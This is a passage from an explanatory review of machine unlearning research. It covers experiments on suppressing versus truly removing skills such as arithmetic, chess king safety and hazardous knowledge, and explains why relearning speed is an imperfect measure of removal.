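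In practice nobody has an oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary unlearning methods. One of them, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens when given a problem of the unwanted kind. Ten steps of this training, compared with 1,000 in the original training, reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. The suppressed model relearned multiplication and division quickly. A new model distilled from it learned them much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle, because distillation copies only a model's outputs and the suppressed model no longer multiplied or divided correctly.

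Distilling into a new model costs about as much as training one from scratch, so they also tried a compromise called UNDO. It partly overwrites the suppressed model's weights before distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives a little noise. The damaged model then learns to imitate the suppressed one until it is nearly as good at the skills to be kept. Larger values of α slowed relearning of the removed capability, and the repair took more compute. An α of 0.2 made a noticeable difference for Korean, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute.

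These experiments are the clearest evidence here that a skill can be removed from a network, although the skill was narrow. The multiplication problems used whole numbers from 1 to 20, which gives only 400 ordered pairs. The training data contained hundreds of thousands of questions, so most of the test questions probably reused pairs from training. The model could have stored a multiplication table instead of learning a procedure, and a table may be easier to remove. UNDO also did less well on a larger model. When Lee and colleagues used it to remove knowledge of biological and cyber hazards from Gemma-2-2B, relearning slowed, but general knowledge scores fell by an average of 4.88%. Some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that too little distillation caused the weaker result.

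*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) measured the head start in two other skills by comparing models that had lost a skill with models that had never been taught it. The chess skill was king safety, which means avoiding moves that expose one's own king to capture. Both groups started out giving the same total probability to legal moves, but the models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many training tokens to acquire it as the models that had lost it. For closing rings in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text, they needed 4 to 11 times as many.

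In another test, training resumed without examples in which the king was in check. Models that had lost the skill through gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted examples, reached a king-safety score of 0.81 to 0.91 within 12 steps. The other models' scores changed by less than 0.03. The gradient-ascent models could hardly have learned the skill from nothing in so few steps on such indirect data, so most of it must have been in their weights already.

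### Networks whose weights can be read

In a large model, researchers usually have to infer what remains in the weights from how quickly the model relearns. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used networks small enough to inspect directly. Each two-layer network learns a logical formula. A typical formula has 16 true-or-false inputs in four groups of four, called clauses, and is true if every input in at least one clause is true. After training, some first-layer neurons have large positive weights on the inputs of a particular clause, so a researcher can see in the weights which clauses the network detects.

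Kodama and colleagues compared three ways of making each network stop detecting one clause while still detecting the others: gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the unwanted clause, then moves the original weights the same distance in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original using only data about the other clauses.

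They then trained the edited networks further and counted the passes through the data until the network again detected at least 80% of the examples of the missing clause. The second column gives the cosine distance between the old and new clause weights, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions.

| Method | Change in clause weights | Training on the missing clause | Training on the other clauses | Training on all clauses |
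|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 37 (54% did not recover) | 9 |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 14 (17% did not recover) | 10 |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | none recovered | none recovered |

The counts are medians, and training stopped after 60 passes. Gradient ascent and task vectors completely stopped the networks from detecting the clause but barely changed the pattern of weights for it. Many of these networks could detect the clause again after training that never included it.

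To explain this recovery, Kodama and colleagues compared the weight changes from further training with those from task vectors. Between 91% and 100% of the size of the later change lay along the same line as the earlier one, compared with about 42% for a random direction in four dimensions. They conclude that further training tends to restore the original weights. This is plausible, but the four inputs of a clause play the same role, so any training might raise or lower their weights together, which alone would put the two changes on the same line.

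The distilled networks had new weights, as in the arithmetic experiment, and behaved much more like networks that had never learned the clause. It is unclear how far this result applies to transformers, where a skill can be spread over many layers and share neurons with other skills.

### Why relearning speed is an imperfect measure

Relearning tests can uncover a skill that output tests miss, but the further training they use can also teach that skill. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that even a model that never saw the forgotten data may learn some of the same information from other data. *BLUR* (2025) found that further training brought answers closer to the original ones for all the unlearning methods and datasets it tested, even when the new text had little to do with the forgotten subject. A rise in the score is therefore hard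 to interpret without running the same training on a model that never had the skill.

The speed of relearning also depends on the training data and settings. The distilled networks in the previous table recovered the missing clause after 17 passes through examples of that clause, but not within 60 passes through all the data. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* found that models usually needed fewer examples to relearn when the new examples had the same format as those used for unlearning. A tester who doesn't know that format may underestimate what remains. Recovery tests that don't retrain the model can miss it altogether. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that further training brought back forgotten information, but storing the weights at lower precision did not.

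Slow relearning is not proof of removal, either. *UNO* (2025) tested relearning in networks that generate images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all the edited networks recovered less of the forgotten class than a network retrained without it. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, they all recovered more than the retrained network. The edited MNIST networks cannot have contained less of the forgotten class than a network never trained on it, so something else must have slowed their relearning, perhaps because their weights were hard for ordinary training to change.

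Developers could produce such resistance deliberately. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes a longer delay before the network relearns an explicit goal of unlearning. That is reasonable if the aim is to make misuse harder. But once a method has been optimised to delay relearning under one kind of further training, a good result on that test is weaker evidence that the machinery is gone, and testers would need to try other kinds of training.

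Choosing the comparison model is difficult too. A model that can add will probably learn to multiply faster than one that cannot, so the comparison model should lack the skill but match the edited model in everything else. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* estimated how much the rest of the training data contributed to learning king safety in chess. Leaving out closely related positions reduced that contribution by 63%, compared with 33% or 19% for leaving out random ones. How fast the comparison model learns the skill therefore depends on which related data its designers count as part of it.

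### Traces of facts in token embeddings

Knowledge of particular facts can survive in parts of a model that a skill may not use. Most methods for erasing facts edit the model's MLP layers. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that these methods leave traces of the facts in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. For example, the embedding of "Hogwarts" could preserve its association with Harry Potter even after edits to every MLP.

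They developed an additional edit, EMBER, which breaks embeddings down into shared components and subtracts those related to the unwanted subject. It changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each subject. They tested it on 18 subjects with multiple-choice questions, for which guessing gives 25%. After erasure, they trained the model on a few paragraphs about the subject and tested it again. Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.4% of the questions correctly before any edit. RMU, CRISP and SNMF are three methods that edit MLPs:

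| Edit | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF and EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

With RMU, accuracy after erasure was almost the same with and without EMBER, but after further training it differed by 23 percentage points. Suslik and colleagues did not compare these figures with those of a model that had never been trained on the subjects, so some of the regained accuracy may be new learning from the paragraphs. But new learning would not explain the difference between the two versions of RMU, since both received the same training.

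The result also depended on the form of the question. After CRISP, the model's accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 67.1% to 4.8%, but it still scored 36.9% on multiple-choice questions, well above chance.

The MLP edits may also be shallow. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) identified vectors in MLP weights that promote words about a single subject, such as Netflix or the Olympic Games. Existing unlearning methods stopped models from discussing the subject but hardly changed these vectors.

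Researchers can look for traces of a subject like Harry Potter in its distinctive vocabulary, such as "Hogwarts". Multiplication has no comparable words, and it shares its number tokens with addition, so editing those tokens' embeddings would probably damage both skills. A model may also be able to rebuild a skill from other skills, for instance by multiplying through repeated addition, whereas it cannot work out a fact like the name of a fictional school.

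### What attribute erasure is for

A defender of INLP and LEACE could object that none of these standards applies to them, because they are meant for fairness and causal analysis, not for removing skills. For those purposes, preserving skills is a success. The classifier in the biographies experiment was meant to keep recognising professions, and an experiment on one variable is easier to interpret if the rest of the network still works. In both cases, it is also useful that the eraser can be taken out again.

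This is a good defence of the methods, but it does not show that guarding a variable removes a skill. It also does not show that linear guardedness is enough for fairness, which depends on a classifier's decisions and so requires evidence about its outputs.
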